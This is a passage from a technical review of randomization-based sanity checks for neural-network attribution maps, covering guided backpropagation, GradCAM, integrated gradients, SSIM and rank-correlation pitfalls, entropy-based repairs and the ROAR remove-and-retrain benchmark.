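The gradient and GradCAM maps changed drastically as soon as the top layer was randomized, and SmoothGrad also passed the test. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps throughout. Adebayo and colleagues also tested a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Its guided backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable from those of a completely random network, so a doctor who relied on such a map would learn nothing about how the network estimates age.

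The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still visibly showed the object after every weight was randomized. With signs included, however, their rank correlations on Inception v3 matched the gradient's, which means that randomization had scrambled which pixels counted for and against the label.

The choice of similarity measure can also change whether a method passes. GradCAM is usually listed as passing, but on Inception v3 it had among the highest SSIM scores, along with guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM. This is likely because GradCAM maps are coarse and smooth, so small windows of two different maps can look alike.

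### Training on shuffled labels

The label test, which the team ran on the small networks, compares the maps of a normal network with those of a network that has memorized permuted labels. Training adjusted all of the memorizing network's weights, so they aren't random, but it couldn't learn what a seven looks like from permuted labels.

Gradient and SmoothGrad maps again changed substantially. GradCAM maps also changed, and their highlighted areas became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly, but most of the digit still had positive attribution scores. The map therefore looked like a plausible explanation even though the network had learned nothing general about digits. In the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps, many attributions changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst who judged these maps by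 eye could mistake them for legitimate explanations.

The label test is harder to interpret than the weight test. One of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out that the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorize that image. A correct method might then give similar maps for a network trained on the true labels and one trained on shuffled labels.

### Multiplying an image by noise

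Why does the object stay visible when the weights are random? For gradient times input the formula suggests an answer, because one of its two factors is the image itself. Adebayo and colleagues isolated this effect by leaving the network out. They took an image $x$ and two unrelated random vectors $u$ and $v$, and compared the maps

$$x_i u_i \quad \text{and} \quad x_i v_i.$$

The two maps stayed similar even when the random vectors were very different.

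Suppose, for example, that 80% of the pixels in a picture of a digit are black (0) and the rest are white (1). Every black pixel scores 0 in both maps. If we ignore signs, the black pixels tie for last place in both maps and the white pixels fill the top fifth in random order, so the rank correlation between the maps is about 0.98. If we include signs, each white pixel lands at the top or the bottom of the ranking by chance, and the correlation averages zero.

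Near-zero similarity between random maps is therefore the wrong baseline for a method that multiplies by the input. On such a digit, two maps that share only the picture reach an unsigned correlation of 0.98, so a high unsigned correlation after randomization does not prove that the method ignores the weights. The signed correlation is more informative because the picture alone does not raise it.

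Black pixels have a special role in this calculation, which the peer reviewer found reasonable for MNIST, where black means no pen stroke, but not for photographs, where black is a colour like any other. The reviewer expected the effect to be weaker on ImageNet. The published paper reports that the input also dominates on ImageNet images.

Integrated gradients contains a similar factor, the distance from the reference input. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the attribution scores are $(x_i - x'_i)\,w_i$, as shown earlier. With random weights and a black reference input, these scores form a noisy copy of the image that still shows the object's outline. The gradient of the same model is $w$ alone, which looks like static when the weights are random, so the gradient passes the weight test for this model.

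### Edges from an untrained filter

The gradient of a convolutional network can also produce an outline without any training. Adebayo and colleagues showed this with a network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter across a grey image, sets negative results to zero (a step called a ReLU) and adds up the rest. Most image networks contain many ReLUs.

The same thing happens with a single row of pixels and a filter with three arbitrary weights:

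$$h_i = 0.5\,x_{i-1} - 0.9\,x_i + 0.6\,x_{i+1}, \qquad F(x) = \sum_i \max(0, h_i).$$

Let $m_i$ be 1 where $h_i$ is positive and 0 elsewhere. Each pixel feeds into three filter positions, so its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = 0.6\,m_{i-1} - 0.9\,m_i + 0.5\,m_{i+1}.$$

The table gives the results for a row that is dark on the left, bright on the right, and continues at the same brightness in both directions.

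| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness $x_i$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter result $h_i$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

In the flat parts, every filter position is active, so the gradient is the same whether the brightness is 1 or 5. At the edge, one position switches off and the gradient changes for the three pixels around it. A map of these gradients would show a line where the brightness changes. A filter with only positive weights would instead be active everywhere and give a flat map.

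The gradients in the table are the correct derivatives of this network. The peer reviewer argued more generally that a one-layer convolutional network is in effect an edge detector followed by pooling, so edges in its explanation may not be a fault of the method. Still, the example shows that an outline in a map is not evidence that the network was trained.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. For some methods, the two looked strikingly similar. When the team blacked out everything in an image except the edges and computed the maps again, the results of guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM looked much the same. An object's edges often lie where people expect the evidence for its label to be, so a viewer can easily mistake an edge map for an account of the classifier's reasoning.

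Even a method that ignores the weights may reflect the network's architecture. Random convolutional networks can remove noise from a picture or fill in missing parts, so their structure is not trivial. Adebayo and colleagues would allow such methods only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough, which excludes debugging a trained model.

### How guided backpropagation copies the image

The edge detector is an analogy. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that guided backpropagation approximately reconstructs its input in a random network.

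The proof depends on what happens at each ReLU. Let $y$ be the unit's input, and let $R$ be the gradient that arrives from the layers above. The method then passes a value $T$ to the layers below. DeconvNet, an older method, differs from both the gradient and guided backpropagation at this step.

| Method | Value passed down |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $T = R$ if $y > 0$, otherwise 0 |
| DeconvNet | $T = R$ if $R > 0$, otherwise 0 |
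| Guided backpropagation | $T = R$ if $y > 0$ and $R > 0$, otherwise 0 |

Suppose a network has one layer of random filters, a ReLU and one layer of random output weights. An image patch has only two pixels, $(1, 0)$, and each filter has two weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. A filter is active on this patch if its first weight is positive. The active filters average about $(0.8, 0)$, which points in the same direction as the patch.

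Guided backpropagation computes a weighted sum of the active filters. It discards negative output weights, so the filters can't cancel one another, and with enough filters the sum points along the patch. The same happens at every patch, so the attribution is an approximate copy of the image. The copy is inexact partly because the sum has the same length for bright and dark patches. The label has no effect because every label's output weights are equally random.

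The ordinary gradient keeps the negative output weights, which are as common as the positive ones, so the terms cancel and leave noise. DeconvNet discards the negative output weights but includes inactive filters. These point in all directions, so DeconvNet also returns noise in this simple network. Many image networks contain a max-pooling layer, which passes on only the largest value in each small area. That value usually comes from an active filter, so DeconvNet also reconstructs the image in these networks.

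The number of filters needed depends mainly on their size, and Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand 3 × 3 filters are enough for a colour image. In experiments with larger filters, 256 were enough to give a recognizable picture of a cat. A random network without local filters, with each unit connected to the whole image, gave only noise with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 units and a smaller image, it did worse than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

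The theorem is about random weights, and training changes the result somewhat. In VGG-16, an image classifier, trained filters respond to particular patterns such as edges, so guided backpropagation recovers only the parts of the image that contain these patterns. The map is cleaner but still depends very little on the label. Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet images and compared each image's maps for two randomly chosen labels. The gradient maps differed far more than those from guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

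They also randomized VGG-16 in parts. When the convolutional layers were trained, guided backpropagation produced almost the same map whether the final dense layers were trained or random. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred the map, and randomizing one in the middle made it show much more of the background. Adebayo and colleagues describe some methods as independent of the model, which is too strong for guided backpropagation in this network. Its map depends on the early filters, which determine what parts of the picture remain, but hardly on the layers that turn those parts into a label.

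### From classifiers to object detectors

The tests soon became a standard that new methods had to meet. Gupta and Arora (2019) proposed a modification to help existing methods pass. It computes a map for every label and makes the labels compete for each pixel, to remove less relevant pixels from the map. In 2021, *CAMERAS* introduced a relative of GradCAM and presented the method's success under cascading randomization as one of its merits. Another of the 2018 peer reviewers had noted that the tests can identify bad explanations but not really good ones, so optimizing for the tests would not take the field much further.

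Object detectors are harder to explain than classifiers because they draw a box around each object as well as naming it, and each of the box's coordinates is an output that needs an explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the weight test to three detectors, using guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each. They judged the maps for 15 images by six visual signs, such as whether the random network's map had a different texture or resembled the output of an edge detector. Each sign added or subtracted a point, and a method got an extra point if at least one sign was favourable, for a maximum score of 7.

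| Detector | Guided backpropagation, plain and smoothed | Integrated gradients, plain and smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The detector mattered more than the attribution method. Guided backpropagation got the top score on EfficientDet-D0 because the network has no ReLUs, so the method has nothing to modify and returns the ordinary gradient. This agrees with the account by Nie and colleagues. On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern that remained when the weights were random. The pattern moved across the image, but the maps still scored as similar on SSIM.

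It is unclear whether Faster R-CNN passes the weight test. Padmanabhan and colleagues write that all the methods pass, but elsewhere they say that this detector fails. Their scoring may explain the contradiction, because they count a single favourable sign as a pass. A total of 1 means that three signs were favourable and three unfavourable. They used 15 images and judged the results by eye, so their ranking of the detectors is tentative at best.

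For the label test, the researchers used sonar images of rubbish on the seabed because training a detector on everyday photographs would have taken too long. They gave the objects random class labels, added noise to the positions of the bounding boxes and trained an SSD detector until its average precision on the training set was 80%. No method failed the test, but for some objects the attribution maps from the normal and randomized detectors differed only in intensity and texture, so the researchers recommend running the test separately for each class.

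The tests are less established for text. Sarpong and Commey list them among the standard evaluations for image networks, but for language they list comparisons with words that people marked as evidence and tests that remove the highest-scoring words. They also recommend planting a known shortcut in the training texts, such as a word that gives away the label, and checking that a method ranks it highly. The experiments on randomized language models described earlier apply the same principle as the weight test, but to descriptions of internal units rather than attributions to words.

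The July 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey still describes both tests as necessary but not sufficient. Its reporting checklist calls for any study that uses attributions to report the result of at least one of them. The survey's summary of the 2018 results lists integrated gradients and gradient times input simply as passing, which leaves out that their attributions still showed the digit on a network that had memorized random labels.

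## What passing or failing a randomization test shows

Either result of the weight test can be misread. If a method's maps stay the same when the weights are random, people tend to conclude that the method ignores the model, but a correct map might also have stayed the same. If the maps change, people tend to conclude that the method is good, but bad maps can change too.

### Pictures with only one thing to highlight

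An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may also respond mainly to the digit, because the rest of the picture is empty. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the two maps can look alike even if the method describes both networks correctly. They suspect that ImageNet has the same problem, since many of its photographs show a single object in the centre.

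They describe this as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the experimenter uses to compare the maps. Their remedy is to include more than one task. Let $S(x; M_t)$ be the map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ the map for a random network. The effect of training on the map is then

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(t \mid x)\,\big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big].$$

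The original test covers only the term of this sum for the standard task. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks for which the other terms should be large. In the simplest, they picked a random half of the MNIST digits, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. For an ordinary digit, the guided backpropagation maps of this network and a random network differed clearly.

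They then added a rectangle or circle to some digit images and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. For the same picture, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

The last task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon. The label always came from the group of classes that included espresso, so the network had to ignore the baboon. A ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy after further training on such pairs. Before that training, and with random weights, both methods' maps covered both photographs. After it, they covered only the espresso.

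This is good evidence against the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. But it consists of example maps, without similarity scores over a test set, so it doesn't show how reliably the method follows what a network has learned. It is also compatible with Nie and colleagues' account, in which the trained filters determine which parts of a picture survive in the map. A network trained to ignore baboons may have filters that no longer respond to them. Each pair contains only one object that the network learned to name, so the experiment can't show whether the map moves when it is computed for a different label in the same network. Guided backpropagation did badly on that test in Nie and colleagues' experiments.

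### How much a correct map should change

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two evaluations. The researchers took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each with blurred copies, and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although it does worse than all three on the weight test. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also beat those three. LRP passes the output back through the network and divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it.

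Several members of the team had helped to develop LRP, and they concede that occlusion is an imperfect standard because it produces unnatural images. But their explanation of the conflict can be checked without it. Suppose an experimenter randomizes only the upper layers. The network is then

$$f(x, \theta_R) = g\big(\phi(x), \theta_R\big),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and $g$ for the upper layers with random weights $\theta_R$.

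If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel for any $g$, so a correct method must give it a score of zero both before and after randomization. In an experiment with VGG-16, the team kept the layers up to the twelfth and randomized the rest five times. Smooth areas such as a lake or a lawn remained irrelevant throughout, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face continued to stand out.

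Pixels that produce strong activations in $\phi$ also tend to stay important. Suppose four parts of a photograph each activate one channel, and the output is a weighted sum of the four activations. Each part contributes its activation times its channel's weight, so we know the correct attribution for both the trained and the random weights.

| Part | Activation | Trained weight | Contribution | Random weight | Contribution |
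|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 | −0.7 | −7.0 |
| Wool | 8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| Grass | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Sky | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The output falls from 8.5 to 1.3, so randomization has badly damaged the model. But the head and the wool still have the largest absolute contributions, and the sky still contributes nothing. The rank correlation between the two columns of absolute contributions is 0.8. A method that returned these correct values would look insensitive to the weights.

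This outcome was likely. For the grass to contribute more than the head, its random weight would have to be more than ten times as large as the head's. The ratio of two independent normal weights with mean zero has a Cauchy distribution, so the probability is

$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(10) \approx 6\%.$$

Binder and colleagues prove a general version for groups of channels. The result depends on how many weak channels there are. Ten weak channels together outweigh one that is ten times as strong about 20% of the time, and a hundred do so half the time. The theorem covers a single unit, but the probabilities the team estimated from the activations of three trained networks were low.

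Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it back afterwards, preserve still more. Close to a given image, the output is roughly

$$A(x; \theta_R) + B(x),$$

where only $A$ passes through the random weights. When the team randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 labels remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map barely changed, and it was right not to, because the network's behaviour had barely changed either.

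The order of randomization should therefore matter. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) randomized the layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 both from the top down and from the bottom up. Accuracy fell to chance after the first randomized layer in both cases. But guided backpropagation and one LRP variant, which seemed almost unaffected when randomization started from the top, changed much more when it started from the bottom. The ranking of the methods hardly changed.

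Randomizing only one layer can preserve even more of the original attribution. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.92 after one layer was shuffled alone. At the same layer, the correlation was 0.02 when the layers above it were shuffled too, and −0.18 when the layers below it were.

This defence doesn't apply once every weight is random, because no intact lower layers remain to explain a similar map. Randomizing the layers in either direction ends with such a network, and Adebayo and colleagues used one in their bone-age comparison. Someone defending guided backpropagation there would need Yona and Greenfeld's argument that the bones are the main thing to see in the image.

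The defence also doesn't cover maps that don't change at all. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests a variant called SplitLRP by randomizing the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16. The resulting maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Those three layers turn the detected features into labels, so a map that stays the same when they are randomized may describe the features but can't explain why the network preferred one label to another. The paper cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and keeps the test as a complementary diagnostic.

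### Static gets the best score

If a large change in the attribution map counts in a method's favour, the ideal method is one that returns random noise. Two random maps are unrelated whether or not the model's weights were randomized in between.

Binder and colleagues prove this for SSIM. For windows $A$ and $B$ of two maps, SSIM is a product of two factors, and the second is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}.$$

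Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two windows, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and $C_2$ is 0.01, lowering the covariance from 0.5 to zero reduces the factor from 0.50 to 0.005. For given means and variances, zero covariance gives the lowest SSIM unless the covariance can be negative. Random maps have zero covariance on average. The team proves the same for rank correlation and for the squared difference between normalized maps.

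No one would propose static as an explanation, but real methods can contain a good deal of it. In deep networks with ReLUs, the gradient changes so erratically from one input to the next that its statistics resemble noise. Suppose the correct maps before and after randomization have a correlation of 0.6, and a method adds independent noise to each. If the noise has $v$ times the variance of the correct map, the measured correlation is

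$$\frac{0.6}{1 + v}.$$

The correlation falls to 0.3 when there is as much noise as signal. The method then appears twice as sensitive to the weights, although its explanations are worse.

A lower similarity score can therefore mean that a method follows the weights more closely or that it is noisier, and the score doesn't show which. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show only whether randomization affects the explanation, and that it shouldn't be used to choose between two methods that both pass.

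Researchers have used the randomization test to choose between attribution methods anyway. *LightX3ECG* (2022), which explains a classifier of heart recordings, randomized the final layer and found average correlations of 0.10 and 0.11 on two datasets for its own method, against 0.16 and 0.18 for SHAP. The paper reports that both methods passed but credits its own with the lower correlation. Random attributions would have scored better than either method, with an average correlation of about zero.

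*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) continues the practice. It randomizes ten layers and scores the result as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps. A method that returned new random noise each time would score close to the maximum of 1. It would also pass the paper's second test, which shuffles the image's pixels and requires the explanation to change.

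### One pair of maps, several verdicts

Even whether a method passes the test depends on how the experimenter prepares and compares the maps. In the table of four image parts, the rank correlation is 0.8 for absolute contributions but −0.2 for signed ones, because the head changes from the strongest evidence for the label to the strongest evidence against it.

Integrated gradients was at the centre of an early dispute about the signs of attributions. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper that preceded their full study, reported that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained ones. In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, repeated the comparison on 50 MNIST images. The rank correlation after randomization was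 close to 1 with absolute values and zero with signs, as in the earlier calculation for a mostly black digit. Leaving out the black pixels lowered the correlation between absolute values to about 0.4.

Sundararajan and Taly traced the 0.4, which looks like a partial failure, to multiplication by the input. They multiplied the same images by pairs of random vectors, took absolute values and got an average correlation of 0.424 on the nonzero pixels. A method that multiplies by the input should therefore produce about this correlation even if it depends fully on the weights.

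The way the maps are scaled can also affect the result. Adebayo and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute value. Suppose a map has 99 pixels with a score of 1 and one with a score of 10. Dividing by the maximum reduces the 99 pixels to 0.1, so a single outlier sets the scale for the whole map. Binder and colleagues instead divide by the square root of the average squared score, which is 1.41 here and leaves the 99 pixels at 0.71. The choice between these methods affects SSIM but not rank correlation.

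After randomization, the network's output for the original label drops, and the integrated gradients scores add up to nearly zero. Any rescaling also hides this change, which completeness would reveal.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, separated the effect of the input from that of the gradients. They ran integrated gradients with and without the factor $x_i - x'_i$ on an Inception network while randomizing its layers from the top. From the third randomized layer on, the maps without the factor looked random, while those with it still showed the object. Removing the factor cut SSIM roughly in half, but rank correlation was close to zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was randomized. The factor therefore appears to make the method fail the test when similarity is measured by SSIM,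 but not when it is measured by rank correlation, where it makes no difference.

They repeated the experiment on BERT, which they had trained to classify sentences from film reviews. The explanations became dissimilar after the first randomized layer, whether or not they were multiplied by the embedding. A word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding, and the positive and negative scores largely cancel. An embedding also has no visible structure like the outline of a bird, so multiplying by it leaves no recognizable trace.

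Kokhlikyan and colleagues concluded that attribution maps are more sensitive to randomized weights for text than for images. Some of this difference arises because their main comparison used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used rank correlation for both, the typical value was close to zero for each, though the values varied more for text. Their advice to compare explanations with and without the factor doesn't depend on their conclusion about text and images.

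Cosine similarity can be high even when two maps rank the features differently. The maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, because every score is positive and close to 1, but their rank correlation is −0.5. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the measures can differ in practice. It compares six attribution methods on an image classifier before and after full randomization, and also reports how many of the top 10% of image patches stay in the top 10%. If the maps were unrelated, about a tenth of those patches would stay.

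| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's built-in attribution | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| GradCAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

RISE looks almost completely insensitive to the weights by cosine similarity, but its overlap is no better than chance. Integrated gradients has the lowest cosine similarity of the six methods but the second-highest rank correlation and overlap, so *qZACH-ViT* is wrong to describe it as the most clearly sensitive under every measure. With only 28 examples, the smaller gaps may be due to chance, but the difference between the measures for RISE is too large for that.

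### Averaging out the noise, and measuring entropy

Hedström and colleagues propose two repairs. The first reduces the noise before comparing the maps. The experimenter makes $N$ copies of the input with slight random changes, computes an explanation $e_i$ of each copy for the original model and $\hat{e}_i$ for the randomized one, and compares the averages:

$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{e}_i\right).$$

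Here $\rho$ is a similarity measure, which was SSIM in their experiments. If the noise is independent across copies, averaging divides its variance by $N$. In the earlier example, averaging 50 copies would raise the measured correlation from 0.30 to 0.59, close to the true value of 0.6. The team recommends 50 because the results changed little with more copies.

On ImageNet, the similarity scores of gradient methods rose strongly after averaging, as expected if noise had made these methods look better than they were. The scores of guided backpropagation and one LRP variant barely changed. The largest gap between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for about a tenth of the gap.

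Averaging also changes what the experimenter is testing. The smoothed test of the gradient is close to an ordinary test of SmoothGrad, which averages in the same way. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noisiness may be a real property of a method, one that users will encounter even if the evaluation removes it. And averaging doesn't help against random attributions, because the average of 50 random maps is another random map, and its correlation with a second such average is still about zero.

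The second repair does without a comparison of two maps. It measures how much more complex the explanation becomes when every weight is random:

$$q_{\text{entropy}} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i.$$

To calculate $\xi$, the experimenter sorts the attribution scores into $B$ bins by size, and $p_i$ is the share of the scores in bin $i$. Hedström and colleagues used 100 bins. If 90% of a map's scores fall in one bin and 10% in another, its entropy is 0.33. If the random network's map spreads its scores evenly over four bins, its entropy is 1.39 and $\xi$ is 3.3. Random attributions have the same entropy before and after the network is randomized, so they score about zero and no longer get the best result.

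The reasoning is that a random network has nothing definite to explain, so a correct explanation should become less informative. This is plausible but not guaranteed. A histogram also ignores where the scores are located. If the high scores swapped places with low ones, moving from the sheep to the grass, the entropy would stay the same. The test would then detect no change, even though the explanation would be entirely different.

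Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods and random attributions on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best, and guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. Random attributions ranked lower than in the original test, but not always last. In some settings they were slightly ahead of GradCAM, SmoothGrad or an LRP variant.

The team also measured how reliable the tests were. A reliable test should give stable results after tiny changes to the inputs or weights and different results after disruptive ones. They combined these two requirements into a score from 0 to 1 and calculated it for four groups of methods in each of the four settings.

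| Test | Average reliability | Better than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | |
| Smoothed | 0.62 | 12 of 16 cases |
| Entropy-based | 0.65 | 12 of 16 cases |

At least one of the repairs beat the original in all 16 cases, though sometimes by only 0.001, and many of the differences are within the variation between repeated runs. The case for the entropy-based test is stronger because it needs only two explanations per input and does not reward noise. Researchers have also used it on datasets outside its original group. For example, *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses it to evaluate explanations of satellite images. That study also uses a test that leaves the weights unchanged and compares the maps for two different labels, which can detect an explanation that ignores the label.

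### When a failed test justifies rejection

None of these critics disputes that an explanation of a model has to depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld say so explicitly, as do Binder and colleagues. But if any change in the explanation is enough to pass, the test excludes very little. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods, including guided backpropagation, and the explanations from all of them changed to some degree, so all ten pass the yes-or-no version. Yona and Greenfeld had already warned that this requirement may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

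Failing the test can still be informative. Like Sarpong and Commey, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, treats sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient. Binder and colleagues' work narrows the "necessary" part, because a correct map has to change only as much as the model's behaviour on that image changes. An experimenter should therefore check that the outputs for all the labels changed. A drop in accuracy doesn't establish this, since accuracy fell to chance in both orders of randomization while the maps behaved differently.

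The experimenter also needs to know how similar two maps would be if they shared only the image and the architecture. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather model's predictions of Hurricane Laura and other cases, includes this control. It randomizes all the weights with five seeds, compares the random models' explanations with one another and with the trained model's, and compares all of them with the input. If two random models produce maps with a correlation of 0.4, the same correlation between the trained model's map and a random model's is not evidence that the method is insensitive to training. If the maps from the trained and random models are all nearly identical, either the method is insensitive to the weights or the image contains nothing else to highlight. Repeating the comparison on pictures with two objects can distinguish between these explanations.

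Binder and colleagues suggest going further by leaving out pixels to which the intact layers don't respond and subtracting whatever passes through skip connections. They admit that this is hard to define in general and would have to be adapted to each architecture.

Adebayo and colleagues intended a failed randomization test to rule out a map only for particular purposes. Suppose randomizing the layers that distinguish "sheep" from "cow" completely changes the network's outputs but leaves the map unchanged. Someone who wants to know why the network's output was "cow" should discard the map, but it may still help someone who wants to know which outlines the early layers detected.

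## Random attributions as the floor for deletion tests

The floor for a fidelity metric is the score obtained by removing a real input's features in random order. Noise inputs don't provide this floor, because a correct explanation can score as well on noise as on a photograph.

### Deleting four columns

In the hospital example, the patient's attribution scores are 0.15 for age, 0.10 for blood pressure, 0.08 for smoking and −0.03 for cholesterol. If the model is additive, replacing one of his values with the average patient's lowers his risk by exactly that feature's score. The table shows his risk after each replacement.

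| Columns replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Lowest score first | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

A random order is equally likely to delete each column at any step, so the average curve is a straight line and the floor is an area of 0.25. The correct order gives an area 0.07 lower, and no other order does as well. A method that ranks smoking first, then age, cholesterol and blood pressure gets an area of 0.235, which is only about a fifth of the way from the floor to the best possible area.

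One random order is a poor estimate of the floor. The areas of the 24 orders have a standard deviation of 0.04, which is more than half of the 0.07 difference being measured, so the evaluator should average over many orders. In an image network the pixels interact, so the average curve is not a straight line and the evaluator has to measure it.

### Removing pixels and retraining the network

Deleting pixels removes information, but it also produces pictures unlike any in the network's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the second effect matters. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on pictures damaged the same way reached 63.5%. The damaged pictures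 therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

They proposed a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
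4. Measure their average accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy counts in the method's favour.

The team ran ROAR on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). They used two controls that ignore the network, random attributions and an edge filter, and expected every method to beat both. The table gives the accuracy after 90% of the pixels are removed.

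| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge filter | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| Squared SmoothGrad of the gradient | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad of the gradient | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

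The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every removal level, but their figures show guided backpropagation slightly ahead at 10% on all three datasets. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. On Birdsnap, removing the top 90% of pixels according to smoothed gradients lowered the new networks' accuracy by less than two percentage points. Two variants did far better than random removal: Squared SmoothGrad, which squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps.

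Part of the failure came from the signs of the attribution scores. Removing the top 90% of pixels leaves those with the most negative scores, and strong evidence against a label is still informative. Squaring the maps of the three basic methods before ranking the pixels made each method slightly better than random removal. The finding that popular methods do worse than random removal therefore applies to signed rankings.

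The team also ran the opposite test, keeping the highest-scoring pixels and replacing the rest. On Birdsnap, networks trained on the top 10% according to integrated gradients reached 62.6% accuracy, against 37.2% for a random 10%. Integrated gradients was therefore far above the random floor when top pixels were kept, but far below it when they were removed. VarGrad of the gradient showed the reverse pattern on ImageNet, where keeping its top 10% gave 53.4% and keeping a random 10% gave 63.6%. Hooker and colleagues considered keeping pixels the easier task and preferred removal because it separated the methods more clearly. But for integrated gradients on Birdsnap, the bottom 10% of the ranking was nearly as useful as the top 10%. The signs of the attributions may account for some of this, and the next objection covers another possible cause.

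### Reading the label from the gaps

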